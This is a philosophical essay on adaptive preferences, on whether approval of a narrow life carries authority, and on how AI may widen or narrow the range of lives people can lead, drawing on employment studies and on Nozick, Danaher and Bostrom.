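People who change their minds are a further problem for the constraint, and Wilkinson thinks no reading of it handles them sensibly. He mentions Derek Parfit's example of poets whose judgement of their own work gets worse. Such a poet might be proud of her poems at thirty and despise them at seventy. If her latest opinion decides the matter, the poems no longer enriched her life at thirty, simply because her taste declined. If her opinion at the time decides it, the reluctant piano pupil gained nothing from lessons she is now grateful for. If either opinion will do,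 a government that forces people into better lives satisfies the constraint once they become grateful.

Dworkin's main argument for the constraint appeals to integrity, the value of living by one's own convictions. Wilkinson replies that this does not support Dworkin's opposition to paternalism. Other people can't directly compromise someone's integrity, in the ordinary sense of the word. If a congregation drags an unbeliever to its services, he hasn't betrayed his convictions. Integrity can even count against letting people choose. Dworkin holds that when a Jehovah's Witness asks for a blood transfusion that his faith forbids, his right to autonomy entitles him to it. Yet the man is choosing against his own convictions about what makes his life good, so a doctor who cared only about his integrity would refuse.

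These objections make it doubtful that endorsement is necessary for everything good in a life. They do less damage to the proviso, which someone could keep as a condition for approval to deserve weight. But Wayne Sumner, whom Wilkinson cites, thinks people can genuinely endorse a life even after indoctrination taught them to value it. A rival condition might be that they now respond to reasons. Suppose a retired sailor reached the settlement and described a happy life at sea. Ines's approval would deserve much more weight if she would listen and might change her mind than if she would dismiss him whatever he said.

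### Acceptance produced by power

Bernard Williams argued in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002) that when people accept a justification for the power others hold over them, their acceptance does not help to justify that power if the power itself produced the acceptance.

Suppose a governor runs every school in a valley and has the children taught that only he can keep raiders away. They grow up and support his rule for that reason. Their support does nothing to justify his rule, because his schools would have produced it even if there were no raiders.

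The principle doesn't show that the governor's rule is illegitimate. If there are raiders and he keeps them away, that may justify his rule, but he can't cite his subjects' support as further justification. It is also hard to say what counts as producing acceptance, since every modern state shapes beliefs through its schools. Williams suggested asking whether people would give up a belief if they understood how they came to hold it. Subjects who discovered that the governor had invented the raiders would probably stop supporting him, but they would still believe in multiplication after learning that his teachers had taught it to them.

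The principle does not apply to Ines's fondness for the orchards, because a desert holds no power over her and needs no justification. It would apply to the congregation's elders if they controlled the school and then cited their former pupils' approval as a reason to keep controlling it.

### The fox and the grapes

The social theorist Jon Elster introduced the term *adaptive preference* in *Sour Grapes* (1983), using the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Ines's opinion of sailors looks much the same. But Enoch shows that some responses to a lack of options involve no adaptive preference.

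A fox's rejection of grapes he can't easily reach shows an adaptive preference only if he would now refuse them even if he could have them easily, and if he came to feel this way because he couldn't. His preference isn't adaptive if he still thinks the grapes are sweet and eats something plainer as his second choice, or if he gives up because he has learned that the climb is dangerous.

We therefore need to know which alternatives a person prefers their life to. One of Enoch's examples is a teenager who would most like to be a great composer, then a philosopher, then a lawyer. She learns she lacks the talent to compose. Her preference for philosophy over law hasn't changed, so it isn't adaptive. She would have an adaptive preference if she came to prefer being a philosopher to being a great composer. Similarly, a Mormon woman who prefers a polygamous marriage to staying single in her community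 may be choosing the best of her bad options. Her preference looks adaptive only if she would also choose that marriage over life in a more equal society.

The settlement's survey asked people whether they approved of their way of life, so we can't tell from the answers how many of them have adapted. Someone might approve of that way of life as a decent one and still board the first ship, though Ines says she wouldn't.

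Enoch thinks there is usually something irrational about an adaptive preference. If someone offers you money to believe that the number of stars is even, you have a reason to get yourself to believe it, but no evidence about the stars. In the same way, the pain of wanting something you can't have is a reason to stop wanting it, but it isn't evidence about whether the thing is worth having. Adapting may still be sensible, and for people living under oppression it can be a way to survive. Enoch denies that this kind of irrationality makes a preference less the person's own.

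A lack of options does make the resulting approval less informative. Ines changed her opinion of seafaring for reasons that had nothing to do with life at sea, so her opinion is poor evidence of whether sailors are shallow.

### What adaptation does to autonomy

Elster objected to adaptation because it works unconsciously. He contrasted it with *character planning*, in which people deliberately change what they want. If Tomas decides that his longing to be a doctor is doing him no good and cultivates an interest in trees, he is in charge of the change, whereas Ines was not in charge of hers. Enoch finds the contrast too simple, because causes we are unaware of help shape many, perhaps all, of our preferences. A man may love the smell of cinnamon because of his grandmother's kitchen without knowing why.

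In *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences* (2011), Colburn answers the cinnamon case by arguing that an influence undermines autonomy when it is covert, meaning the person could not know about it and keep the preference on that basis. The man can learn about his grandmother's kitchen and go on loving cinnamon. Ines could hardly say "I think sailors are shallow because no ship came for me" and go on thinking it. Since her opinion depends on her not seeing where it came from, she has not decided on it for herself. Tomas passes the test because he knows why he took up trees.

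Enoch's main example is harder for Colburn. A woman in a strongly patriarchal society goes hungry so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need. She identifies with this preference completely, and none of her deeper desires conflict with it. We can add that she knows her upbringing made her this way and is proud of it. Nothing is then hidden from her, yet it seems wrong to call her preference fully autonomous. Enoch thinks her wholeheartedness may only show how deeply she is oppressed. He does not think the problem is the content of the preference, because a woman under no such pressure might make the same sacrifice out of love.

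Enoch proposes that a preference is less than fully autonomous if injustice towards the person shaped it. The fox in Aesop's fable of the sour grapes is unlucky, but nobody has wronged him. In Enoch's variation, the fox was entitled to the grapes and could have reached them, but Aesop took them away because he needed a fable. The fox's new dislike of grapes would then not be autonomous.

For Enoch, an injustice makes a preference less autonomous only if it shapes the preference in the right way. Someone whose kidnapper locks him in a room with a piano for years may come to love playing, and that love seems to be his own. Enoch admits that he can't say exactly why this case is different. He also thinks the loss of autonomy comes in degrees, depending on how serious the injustice was and how large a part it played. And people can make such a preference their own, perhaps by understanding its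 origin and still endorsing it. This brings him closer to Colburn, since both think it matters whether a preference can last once the person knows where it came from.

### When nobody caused the shortage

Ines's options were limited by geography, and the accounts differ on whether adaptation has made her preference for the settlement less autonomous. The table shows the answer under each account.

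| What happened | Elster | Colburn | Enoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ship came, and Ines changed her mind without realising why | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| No ship came, and Ines deliberately trained herself to want other things | No | No | Probably not |
| The council unjustly turned ships away, and Ines changed her mind without realising why | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The council unjustly turned ships away, and Ines deliberately trained herself to want other things | No | No | Yes, unless she has made the preference her own |

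Enoch considers people whom hardship has taught to settle for very little. He thinks their preferences may be fully autonomous if there was no injustice and those preferences don't conflict with their deeper desires. But he agrees with Raz that a person's choices do not realise the value of autonomy without an adequate range of options. On his view, Ines's approval could be fully her own even though her life is not very autonomous.

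Part of this disagreement goes away once we ask what the approval is being used for. Suppose a landslide cuts off one village and hostile neighbours unjustly blockade another, and both sets of villagers come to approve of their narrowed lives in the same unconscious way. An outsider who wants to know whether life is good there should discount both villages' approval equally, because a landslide can distort people's judgement as much as a blockade can. Elster and Colburn explain this better than Enoch does. But nobody has to defend the landslide, whereas the neighbours might defend the blockade by saying that the villagers are happy with it. The cause then matters a great deal, because the neighbours are relying on approval that their own wrongdoing produced. Williams and Enoch both explain why that defence doesn't work.

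### Does everyone adapt?

Even the most privileged people have limited options and tend to value what they can get. Pettigrew (2024) points out in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?* that if no adaptive preference were fully autonomous, and other people were therefore freer to interfere with choices that express one, hardly anybody's choices would be safe from interference.

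Elster's account is the most exposed to this objection, because so much of what people want has unconscious causes. Colburn can exempt any preference that would survive the person's discovery of its cause. Enoch treats only preferences shaped by injustice as less than fully autonomous, but on a demanding theory of justice these could still be numerous. He accepts this as sad but believable, and he blames politics rather than his theory.

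Pettigrew doubts that injustice always has this effect. He imagines a gay man in a violently homophobic society who prides himself on solving his problems alone. The man can't end the attacks and police intimidation by himself, so he grudgingly joins a group of activists. In time he comes to love working with them, and would now choose to fight alongside them even if he could win alone. Injustice directly shaped this preference, yet the preference seems to be his own. Enoch could reply that the man has made it his own by living with it knowingly for years. That is plausible, but it means that a critic can't dismiss people's approval merely because injustice shaped it, and must also consider how they relate to it now.

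Another of Pettigrew's objections concerns societies that create the preferences they satisfy. In his example, the roles open to women involve caring for others, and the roles open to men reward pursuing their own interests. Women grow up moderately altruistic and men moderately self-centred, so each group likes the roles it gets. If we judge whether this society is oppressive partly by whether people's preferences are satisfied, we need to know which preferences count. But on Enoch's account, which preferences count depends on whether the society is oppressive. Pettigrew worries that there may then be no fact of the matter about whether it is oppressive.

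We can avoid the circularity if whether the society is unjust doesn't depend only on whether people's preferences are satisfied. If women are entitled to a real choice of occupation, closing most occupations to them wrongs them whether or not they mind. A standard for an adequate range of options could provide this independent test. But then we can't conclude that the range is adequate because the people living with it are content, since their contentment is what we were trying to assess.

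### Do people come to like what they can't change?

Daniel Gilbert and Jane Ebert tested a mild form of adaptation in *Decisions and Revisions* (2002). Students on a photography course at Harvard made prints of their two best pictures and had to give one up. Some had to make a final choice at once, while the others could still swap for a few days. The students who couldn't swap ended up liking their print more. People don't seem to foresee this effect. In a talk about the research, Gilbert reported that 66 percent of students chose the arrangement that let them change their minds when they were offered both.

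The chance to swap did not change the quality of the photographs, so the extra liking is not evidence of how good they were. But all these students had chosen between two prints, whereas Ines never chose between the orchards and the sea. The experiment shows an effect of being unable to reverse a choice, and it tested this only with photographs, which matter much less than how a person lives.

In *Reactance versus Rationalization* (2012), Kristin Laurin, Aaron Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons studied how people respond to restrictions. Participants read that lower speed limits in cities would make people safer. Some also read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the change was certain. Others read that the change would probably happen, with a small chance that it would not. Compared with a control group, those who thought the restriction was certain viewed it more favourably,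 while those who thought it might not happen viewed it less favourably. Across two experiments, participants also placed less value on a freedom they were sure to lose and more on one they might still keep.

Laurin followed this with three field studies, reported in *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018). San Franciscans viewed a ban on plastic water bottles more favourably in the days after it took effect than in the days before. She found the same pattern in Ontarians' views of a smoking ban and Americans' views of Donald Trump's presidency. One of the studies was preregistered, meaning she fixed her predictions and analysis in advance. The studies support the general idea that people rationalise what has become real, but they don't repeat the comparison between certain and uncertain restrictions.

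That comparison qualifies Intropi's claim that people tend to turn against an activity they can't avoid, like the guest behind the locked door at Christmas. They may do so mainly while escape still seems possible. If so, the settlement's complete isolation may partly explain why so few people there complain. A rumour of a ship could lower approval without making anybody's life worse, so a fall in approval when a society begins to open up is not good evidence that life there has got worse. This extrapolates from studies of speed limits and water bottles to whole lives, and we can't tell from those studies how strong the effect would be over forty years.

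### How much does approval still show?

A calculation with invented numbers shows how adaptation weakens approval as evidence that a life is good. Suppose all we know about a person's life is that it is equally likely to be good or bad. People who have alternatives approve of a good life 90 percent of the time and of a bad one 30 percent of the time. People without alternatives approve of a good life just as often, but because they have adapted, they approve of a bad one 75 percent of the time. The table applies these rates to 100 good lives and 100 bad ones in each group.

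| | Approve of a good life | Approve of a bad life | Chance that a life is good if the person approves | Chance that a life is good if the person disapproves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With alternatives | 90 | 30 | 90 ÷ 120 = 75% | 10 ÷ 80 = 12.5% |
| Without alternatives | 90 | 75 | 90 ÷ 165 ≈ 55% | 10 ÷ 35 ≈ 29% |

Before asking anyone, we thought there was a 50 percent chance that the life was good. Approval from someone with alternatives raises this to 75 percent, while approval from someone without them raises it only to about 55 percent. The second approval is still weak evidence, because even people who have adapted to a lack of options approve of good lives more often than bad ones.

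The weakening comes entirely from people approving of bad lives. Adaptation might also make people without alternatives more likely to approve of good lives, but that would hardly help. If they approved of good lives 97 percent of the time, their approval would raise the chance that a life is good to only about 56 percent.

When people have no alternatives, their disapproval is stronger evidence about whether their life is good than their approval is. Disapproval lowers the chance that the life is good from 50 to about 29 percent, a much bigger change than approval would make. People who object to the only life they could have led have resisted whatever pressure there was to adapt. An outsider with time for only a few interviews in the settlement might learn more from the 400 who disapprove than from the 9,600 who approve.

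The 96 percent approval among 10,000 people is overwhelming evidence that their life is good only if people in this settlement would approve of a bad life 75 percent of the time, the figure for people without alternatives. But adaptation is probably stronger in a place as isolated as this one than in most others, so they may approve of bad lives more often than that.

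## Is AI widening or narrowing the range of lives people can lead?

Suppose a satellite link brings an AI system to the settlement. The system can teach Tomas all of medicine, which nobody there could do before. It can also diagnose and treat the settlers better than he ever will. By the time he knows what a doctor knows, his neighbours have no reason to consult him. He has the education but can't lead the life he wanted it for, so anyone asking whether AI widens people's options has to count both effects.

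### What AI adds and what it removes

AI adds options partly by giving people new abilities. A shopkeeper who can't program can describe the stock-control software she needs and have it by the evening. AI may also free up people's time by doing work they would rather not do, and raise their real income by making goods cheaper. And it creates new pursuits. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) cites Indeed data showing that 5.7 percent of the job site's US postings in May 2026 included AI-related terms, more than three times the share three years earlier. Not all of these postings are for new occupations, since a firm may just want an accountant who can use a chatbot.

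Abilities, time and income mostly help people take up life-paths that already exist. If a machine picked all the apples and the settlers kept the harvest, Marta would have forty free hours a week but could spend them only on the congregation, her household and the library. In a large city, she might use the same hours to join an orchestra or train as a lawyer. If the harvest went to the machine's owner instead, she would have the free time but lack the income to make use of it.

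AI removes an option when it does the work of an occupation so well or so cheaply that hardly anyone will pay a person to do it. Losing an occupation matters for an adequate range of options when people want that life for its own sake. If machines took over a lead mine and the miners kept their incomes, nobody would lose a way of life worth having. The philosopher John Danaher goes further in *Automation and Utopia* (2019), arguing that work in its present form is bad for most people and that we should welcome its end.

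AI can also make a career attractive while undermining its prospects. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) describes a student who chooses computer science because AI seems to have made the degree valuable. Within a few years, AI has taken over simpler programming tasks, and competition for junior jobs has grown. A career option is much less valuable if it closes while people are still training for it than if it stays open for their working lives.

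### Young workers in exposed occupations

Some of the most detailed evidence about work comes from US payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of firms that use the payroll company ADP. The records cover 3.5 to 5 million employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how easily language models could automate their tasks.

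They found no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. But over the same period, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

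The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because more of them left or lost their jobs. The gap also depends on how people use AI. Using a classification of conversations with the chatbot Claude, the researchers found that young people's employment fell where AI mostly does tasks in place of workers and was flat or rising where it mostly assists them.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused all this. When they accounted for how many graduates work in each occupation, the estimated gap between the most and least exposed groups fell from 18 percentage points to 9. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in the payroll data but only about 2 in a national survey, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two sources match closely for professional, information and financial services, and differ mainly for education, health and public administration.

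A rival explanation is remote work, which makes it harder to train beginners. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job postings in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. A large increase in an occupation's exposure to either AI or remote work, considered separately, predicts a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires. When the two are considered together, the effect of remote work remains, but the effect of AI shrinks sharply and is often indistinguishable from zero. The timing also favours remote work as the explanation. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released.

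Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated this analysis as closely as they could with their own data and found that exposure to AI still predicted a decline. They accept that exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic and then fell back, but they calculate that by mid-2026 these occupations were about 17 points below their pre-pandemic position relative to the least exposed ones. The end of a temporary boom would not explain a drop below the pre-pandemic level. Neither side has isolated the effect of AI.

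Evidence about unemployment is more reassuring. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used a large US household survey and found no spike in unemployment among new graduates in the summer of 2026, compared with either earlier summers or older graduates and young people without degrees. Including people who said they wanted a job but did not count as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase that summer.

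Two other findings count against blaming AI for young people's difficulties. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has also risen over three years among young workers without degrees, who are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) reports a study of more than 21,000 US firms in which entry-level headcount grew by 12 percent over two years at the companies that invested most in AI. That study is weaker evidence than it looks, because firms that are already growing may have more money to spend on AI.

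The unemployment and payroll findings are compatible, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now drives a delivery van is not unemployed, and in the payroll data she would count towards the growth in less exposed occupations. The evidence that fewer young people are entering exposed occupations is fairly strong for the larger American firms that dominate the payroll sample. The evidence on how much of this decline is due to AI is much weaker.

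### What job counts leave out

Even perfect employment figures would be a weak measure of the range of lives people can lead. If the number of translators in a country fell from 10,000 to 5,000, people could still become translators, though with more difficulty, whereas losing all of its 50 bookbinders would eliminate an option and barely change the national statistics. An occupation can also keep its name and the same number of workers while the work itself changes, as when a translator who used to choose every word spends the day correcting a machine's drafts.

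Having a job is also weak evidence of having had a choice of work. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites Federal Reserve Bank of New York data showing that 5.6 percent of recent US graduates were unemployed in the second quarter of 2026, but 42 percent were underemployed, meaning they had jobs that don't usually require a degree. The underemployment figure shows how many people can miss the path they trained for without being counted as unemployed. It doesn't measure the effect of AI, because underemployment among graduates was high long before language models.

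Measures of variety can also be misleading. In November 2022, the two most exposed groups of occupations employed about 57 percent of the 22- to 25-year-olds in the payroll sample. After the 11 percent fall in those groups and the 10 percent rise elsewhere, their share would be about 52 percent, so young workers are now split more evenly between exposed and less exposed occupations. An index based on evenness would show a small gain in variety, even though the split changed because a large set of occupations became harder to enter.

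Occupation is only one of the basic areas of life. Someone whose job prospects have shrunk may still have a wide choice of faiths and forms of family, and payroll data don't cover either.

### How a social form can disappear

The settlement's AI system could leave Tomas without a job, and machines like it could end medicine as a social form, in which patients trust doctors with decisions, colleagues argue over difficult cases and hospitals train beginners. These practices exist because people need other people to treat them. If machines met that need better, the practices would lose their main purpose, and without them nobody could be a doctor in the old sense. Tomas could still study anatomy and pass examinations, but he would have no patients.

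The argument's weakest step is the claim that practices end when their main purpose does. People still sail, weave and shoot arrows, long after engines, mills and guns made these skills unnecessary. Some of medical practice might survive too, since patients may want a person to deliver bad news or answer for a mistake. But what survives may be a different pursuit. People now take up archery for the skill and the company, and armies no longer depend on it. If machines diagnosed and treated patients, the work left to people might be closer to a chaplain's than a doctor's.

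A government could preserve the old practice by forbidding machines to treat patients. Patients would then be sicker than necessary just to keep doctors needed, and a conscientious doctor would not want the job on those terms.

Automation may remove a social form gradually, starting with the tasks beginners do. In *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) ran an experiment with managers at 1,435 German firms. They asked each manager to imagine that the firm had a lasting need for extra capacity, either for standardised work or for work that required judgement and knowledge of the context. Managers who imagined the more complex work were less willing to use AI instead of hiring a beginner, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale, and put slightly more weight on human oversight. The managers expected AI to reduce their hiring over the next two years, more for beginners than for experienced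 staff.

Managers gave these answers in a questionnaire and may act differently when they have a real vacancy. But Rost and Stephany ask how firms will develop experienced workers if AI does the tasks on which beginners used to learn, a question that matters for the paths people's lives can take.

A profession of 1,000 people who each work for forty years needs 25 new entrants a year to stay the same size. If firms take on only five a year, nobody loses a job, but after forty years only 200 people are left. Well before then, some towns will have no one to learn from. A decline this slow takes away few vital options. The loss falls on people who have not yet chosen a career, many of whom won't know that they would have entered this profession.

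### Uniform text and uniform lives

Culture, like work, supplies options, and many researchers worry that language models are making culture more uniform. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, review the evidence and explain why this might happen. A language model learns to predict the next piece of text, which favours common phrases and ideas over rare ones. Training on people's ratings of its answers tends to reduce variety further. Millions of people then consult the same few models, and what these people write may become training data for later models.

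Experiments confirm the first part of this account. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues collected about 26,000 open-ended questions that people had asked chatbots, and compared different models' answers to such questions. In one test, they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the 1,250 answers fell into two clusters, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver. Switching to a different company's model therefore adds less variety than a user might expect.

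Models can also change how people write. Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha (2025) asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about subjects from their own culture, such as a favourite food or festival. Some had an AI system suggesting how to continue their sentences. Indian participants who received suggestions wrote in a more American style than those who didn't. Sourati and colleagues cite research that found stylistic variety declined on Reddit and in scientific writing as people began using language models.

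By contrast, an experiment by Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues (2025) found that seeing many AI ideas made a group's ideas more varied, though individual ideas were no more creative. More than 800 people from over 40 countries thought up unusual uses for everyday objects after reading other people's ideas, sometimes mixed with ideas from ChatGPT. Later participants saw what earlier ones had written, so the researchers could follow how the ideas developed. The results may differ from Agarwal's because Agarwal's participants accepted words into their own sentences, while Ashkinaze's read some examples and then had to produce something new.

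These studies all measure text, which can be uniform even when people's lives are not. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, asked an older Claude model to write love stories about a nurse and found that the nurse was usually a woman in a relationship with a man. This was a small test of one model, but even if every model wrote the same story, we would not know how many men become nurses. People who send almost identical emails could live very differently. Varied writing would not show that lives are varied either, since people with distinctive styles could do the same job and raise the same kind of family.

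Text could still influence lives, since people learn from stories which lives are possible and what makes them worth leading. If unusual lives disappeared from what people read, fewer people might attempt them. To test this, researchers would need to follow users and non-users of AI for years and compare their occupations, faiths and households. Hardly anyone has tried to measure the effect, and doing so would be difficult because heavy users already differ from other people. Mill inferred that lives were converging partly because people read the same things, and there is little more evidence for making the same inference about language models.

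### Chess after Deep Blue

If AI does a pursuit better than anyone, the pursuit may lose its value even though people can still take it up. Chess is the obvious test case. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a program on an ordinary phone can now beat any human player. People still play chess. Chess.com, the largest online chess site, announced in December 2022 that it had 100 million members, though many of those accounts are probably inactive.

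A definition by the philosopher Bernard Suits helps explain why. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), he described playing a game as the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A chess player wants to checkmate her opponent by her own thinking, so copying a computer's moves would not achieve her aim. A doctor wants a patient to recover, and a machine that brings about the recovery achieves that aim. Chess therefore shows that a pursuit can keep its value when machines surpass us, but only where doing it ourselves is part of the aim.

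Even games have changed. In correspondence chess, where players may now consult computers, top-level games almost always end in draws, and humans have much less to contribute. The Go champion Lee Sedol, who lost to the program AlphaGo in 2016, had wanted to be the best at the game. He retired three years later, explaining that even the top human player could no longer be the best. But Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) studied 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021, and found that after programs surpassed humans, the players made better decisions and tried new moves more often.

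Professional chess also depends on spectators who would rather watch people than machines that play better. Singers and athletes can rely on a similar preference, but the public's attention is limited. Spectators might support a few hundred chess professionals in a country, but they could not support a hundred thousand accountants doing calculations by hand.

### Danaher and Bostrom on life after necessity

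Although Danaher welcomes the end of work, he worries that automation will also cut the connection between human effort and important results in other areas, such as science and medicine. One response is to enhance people so they can keep up with machines. He prefers a "virtual utopia", in which people devote themselves to games in a broad sense, meaning pursuits with rules and standards of skill but little at stake. He thinks people could still develop abilities, form friendships and achieve difficult things. He also draws on Robert Nozick's idea of a framework in which people build many kinds of community and move between them. If this worked, it would offer far more life-paths than the settlement does, and probably more than any existing society.

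The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a more extreme possibility in *Deep Utopia* (2024). At first, machines might make only paid work unnecessary, leaving people free to exercise, study and bring up their children. But with advanced enough technology, a drug could replace the exercise, a direct change to the brain could replace the study, and a robot might look after the children better than their parents do. People would then have no practical need for most of their present leisure activities either.

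Bostrom thinks much of value could remain. People could still enjoy themselves and do things for their own sake. They could also adopt goals that only their own effort can satisfy, such as climbing a mountain on foot when a helicopter could drop them at the top. Some purposes also come from other people and from traditions. If a dying woman wants her son in particular to sit with her, no machine can take his place.

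This last kind of purpose suggests that automation threatens some areas of life more than others. Faith and family contain many activities whose point depends on who does them, such as praying or being married, although machines could take over some of the practical work. Occupations are more exposed because customers and patients mostly care about the result.

It also suggests a limit to what games can replace. Suppose the settlement's AI system offers Tomas a league in which players diagnose simulated patients. The cases are as hard as real ones, the other players become his friends, and after ten years he is superb at it. Some people would find this life worth leading, as many chess players find theirs. But Tomas wanted to make sick people well. More leagues would not help him, because nobody else would need what he does in any of them.

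## How much variety would a civilization shaped by AI have to keep?

Suppose machines make new settlements so cheap to build that a civilization builds a thousand of them, with 10,000 people in each. One settlement grows apples, another fishes, a third follows a strict religious rule and a fourth devotes itself to music. Each has its own language, no roads connect them and nobody ever leaves. The civilization contains a thousand life-paths, but Marta, who lives in the settlement that grows apples, has only one available to her.

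The reverse can also happen. In a town where everyone could farm, fish, nurse, teach or enter a monastery, everyone might freely choose to farm. A visitor would then see only one way of life, even though each person had five to choose from.

### Variety for the civilization and range for its members

Sen uses the term "plural monoculturalism" for a society in which different ways of life exist side by side without mixing. In a 2006 Prospect interview, *Identity and Violence*, he distinguishes valuing diversity in itself from valuing it when people have freely chosen it. Butterflies and Wheels' *Secluded Boxes* quotes his example of a girl from a conservative immigrant family who wants to go on a date with an English boy. If her family stops her, the two cultures stay distinct, but she loses a choice.

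Nobody chooses where to be born, so growing up in a community is not an exercise of freedom. Deciding to stay can be one, as Sen points out in an essay reposted by the blogger daveinboca (2006). Sen was writing about Britain, where the girl can at least see the life she is missing. Marta can't see the other settlements, let alone join them. She therefore can't turn them down, so adding 999 of them to hers doesn't change how much authority her approval has.

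Variety across the civilization may make Marta's approval better evidence, because it lets an outsider check how closely approval follows the quality of people's lives. Suppose researchers survey all thousand settlements. If 96 percent of people approve everywhere, even where most children die young, then people in this civilization approve of almost anything, and Marta's approval is very weak evidence. If approval falls to 40 percent in the worst settlements, 96 percent approval in hers is stronger evidence.

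Variety also matters because members' options depend on it. In the town where everyone chose to farm, the first generation turned down four other ways of life. Their children will have no fishers to learn from and no monks to join. A society can therefore have a single way of life and still give each member a wide range of options, but probably not for much longer than a generation.

A civilization also needs many more life-paths than any one person will seriously consider, because most paths appeal to only some people. Suppose each occupation would engage one person in five, and liking one doesn't change the chance of liking another. If ten occupations were open to everyone, about 62 percent of people would find at least two that engaged them. With thirty, about 99 percent would. If each occupation engaged only one person in twenty, it would take about 130 to reach 99 percent. These numbers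 are invented, and real tastes cluster, which leaves some people harder to suit. But a large population plausibly needs dozens of occupations.

### Four civilizations

We can apply the standards of adequacy to four imaginary civilizations. Each has 100 million people, and its machines produce all the food, housing and medicine anyone needs.

In the comfortable civilization, everyone has a garden, a choir, a large family and the same creed. The sealed civilization consists of ten thousand communities like the ones above. In the leisure civilization, people choose among millions of games, shows and resorts, but nothing takes more than a few weeks to master, and friendships, families and congregations require very little of anyone. In the open civilization, people can join orchestras, farming villages, religious orders, mathematical schools and many other groups. Each takes years to learn, and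 anyone can try one, leave with enough money to live on and enter another.

| Civilization | Can people exercise their capacities, or decline to? | Do they have a real choice in the basic areas of life? | Can they carry on with the lives they have built? | Is the range adequate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable | Exercise, yes; decline, no | No | Yes | No |
| Sealed | Depends on the community | No | Yes, while the community lasts | No |
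| Leisure | Yes, though never far | Only between slight variations | Yes | No |
| Open | Yes | Yes | Not always | Yes, for most people |

The comfortable civilization is a larger version of the settlement. Its people use their bodies, minds and affections, but they all live in the same way, so someone who dislikes gardens, choirs and children can't build a life without them, even among 100 million neighbours.

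The sealed civilization fails to give its members an adequate range of options because each community is narrow. Ten sealed countries, each with ten million people and its own universities, faiths and forms of family, could give all their members an adequate range. Being unable to leave would still be a loss, but a much smaller one.

The leisure civilization is a harder case, since it nominally passes Raz's test of human capacities and its people make choices constantly. But someone who spends thirty years on one set of games has much the same life as someone who spends them on another. Their choices are more pleasant than those of the Man in the Pit but hardly more important. A pursuit that takes years to learn changes the person who takes it up and rules out other pursuits, so turning it down is a decision about how to live. An easy life may still be a good one, but people who choose it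 in the open civilization can endorse it with more authority because they could have done something difficult. A society that played chess or made music at the highest level would have demanding pursuits, so Danaher's utopia of games could belong with the open civilization.

The open civilization does worse than the others on vital options. If people are free to leave a village of 300, enough may go that the village closes, and those who wanted to stay lose the life they had built there. Grants and notice periods would soften such losses, but no society can guarantee both free movement and the survival of every community.

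### Nozick's framework for utopia

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) describes something close to the open civilization. Nozick begins with a thought experiment in which you can create any world you imagine and live in it. Each of the other inhabitants may stay or leave for a world they imagine, whose inhabitants have the same right. Nozick calls a world that everyone may leave in this way an *association*, and one that some may not leave an *east-berlin*. An association is stable if no member can imagine another lasting association that they would rather join.

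Nobody can exploit everyone else in a stable association. If you made yourself absolute monarch, your subjects would leave for an otherwise identical world without you. More generally, if the members of any smaller group would each be better off in an association of their own, they will leave. Members' approval of a stable association would carry about as much weight as approval can, because everyone who stayed could have had any other life that people were willing to share with them.

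In Nozick's thought experiment, you imagine a world whose inhabitants have the right to leave. You could get around that right by imagining slaves who want nothing more than to be slaves in your world, and so would never leave. Nozick therefore forbids you to design people in a way that you know will make them want your world, whether by definition or through a history of conditioning. A real civilization could get around the right to leave in a similar way, by having AI tutors raise every child to want the local way of life. Hardly anyone would then leave, even if everyone were free to.

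His rule covers only effects that the designer knows about, since nobody can exploit an effect they are unaware of. This is sensible as a rule against exploitation, but it does not ensure that people's approval is reliable evidence, because conditioning that nobody intended or noticed can distort their judgement just as much.

Nozick's proposal for the actual world is a framework in which people can start communities, join any that will admit them, and leave when they wish. He lists Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, the Buddha, Frank Sinatra and more than thirty others, and asks whether one kind of life could be best for them all. He doubts that anyone could design the best society from scratch, even if there were one. He would rather have people try out many communities, abandon those that work badly and improve the rest.

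Nozick admits that this framework falls short of the thought experiment. A community may not attract enough people to survive, finding out about other communities and moving to them takes time and money, and some communities will try to keep their members ignorant of the alternatives. These problems are worse for him than for most philosophers, because he argues that only a *minimal state* is justified, one that protects people from force, theft and fraud and enforces contracts. Such a state could not tax some people to help others move.

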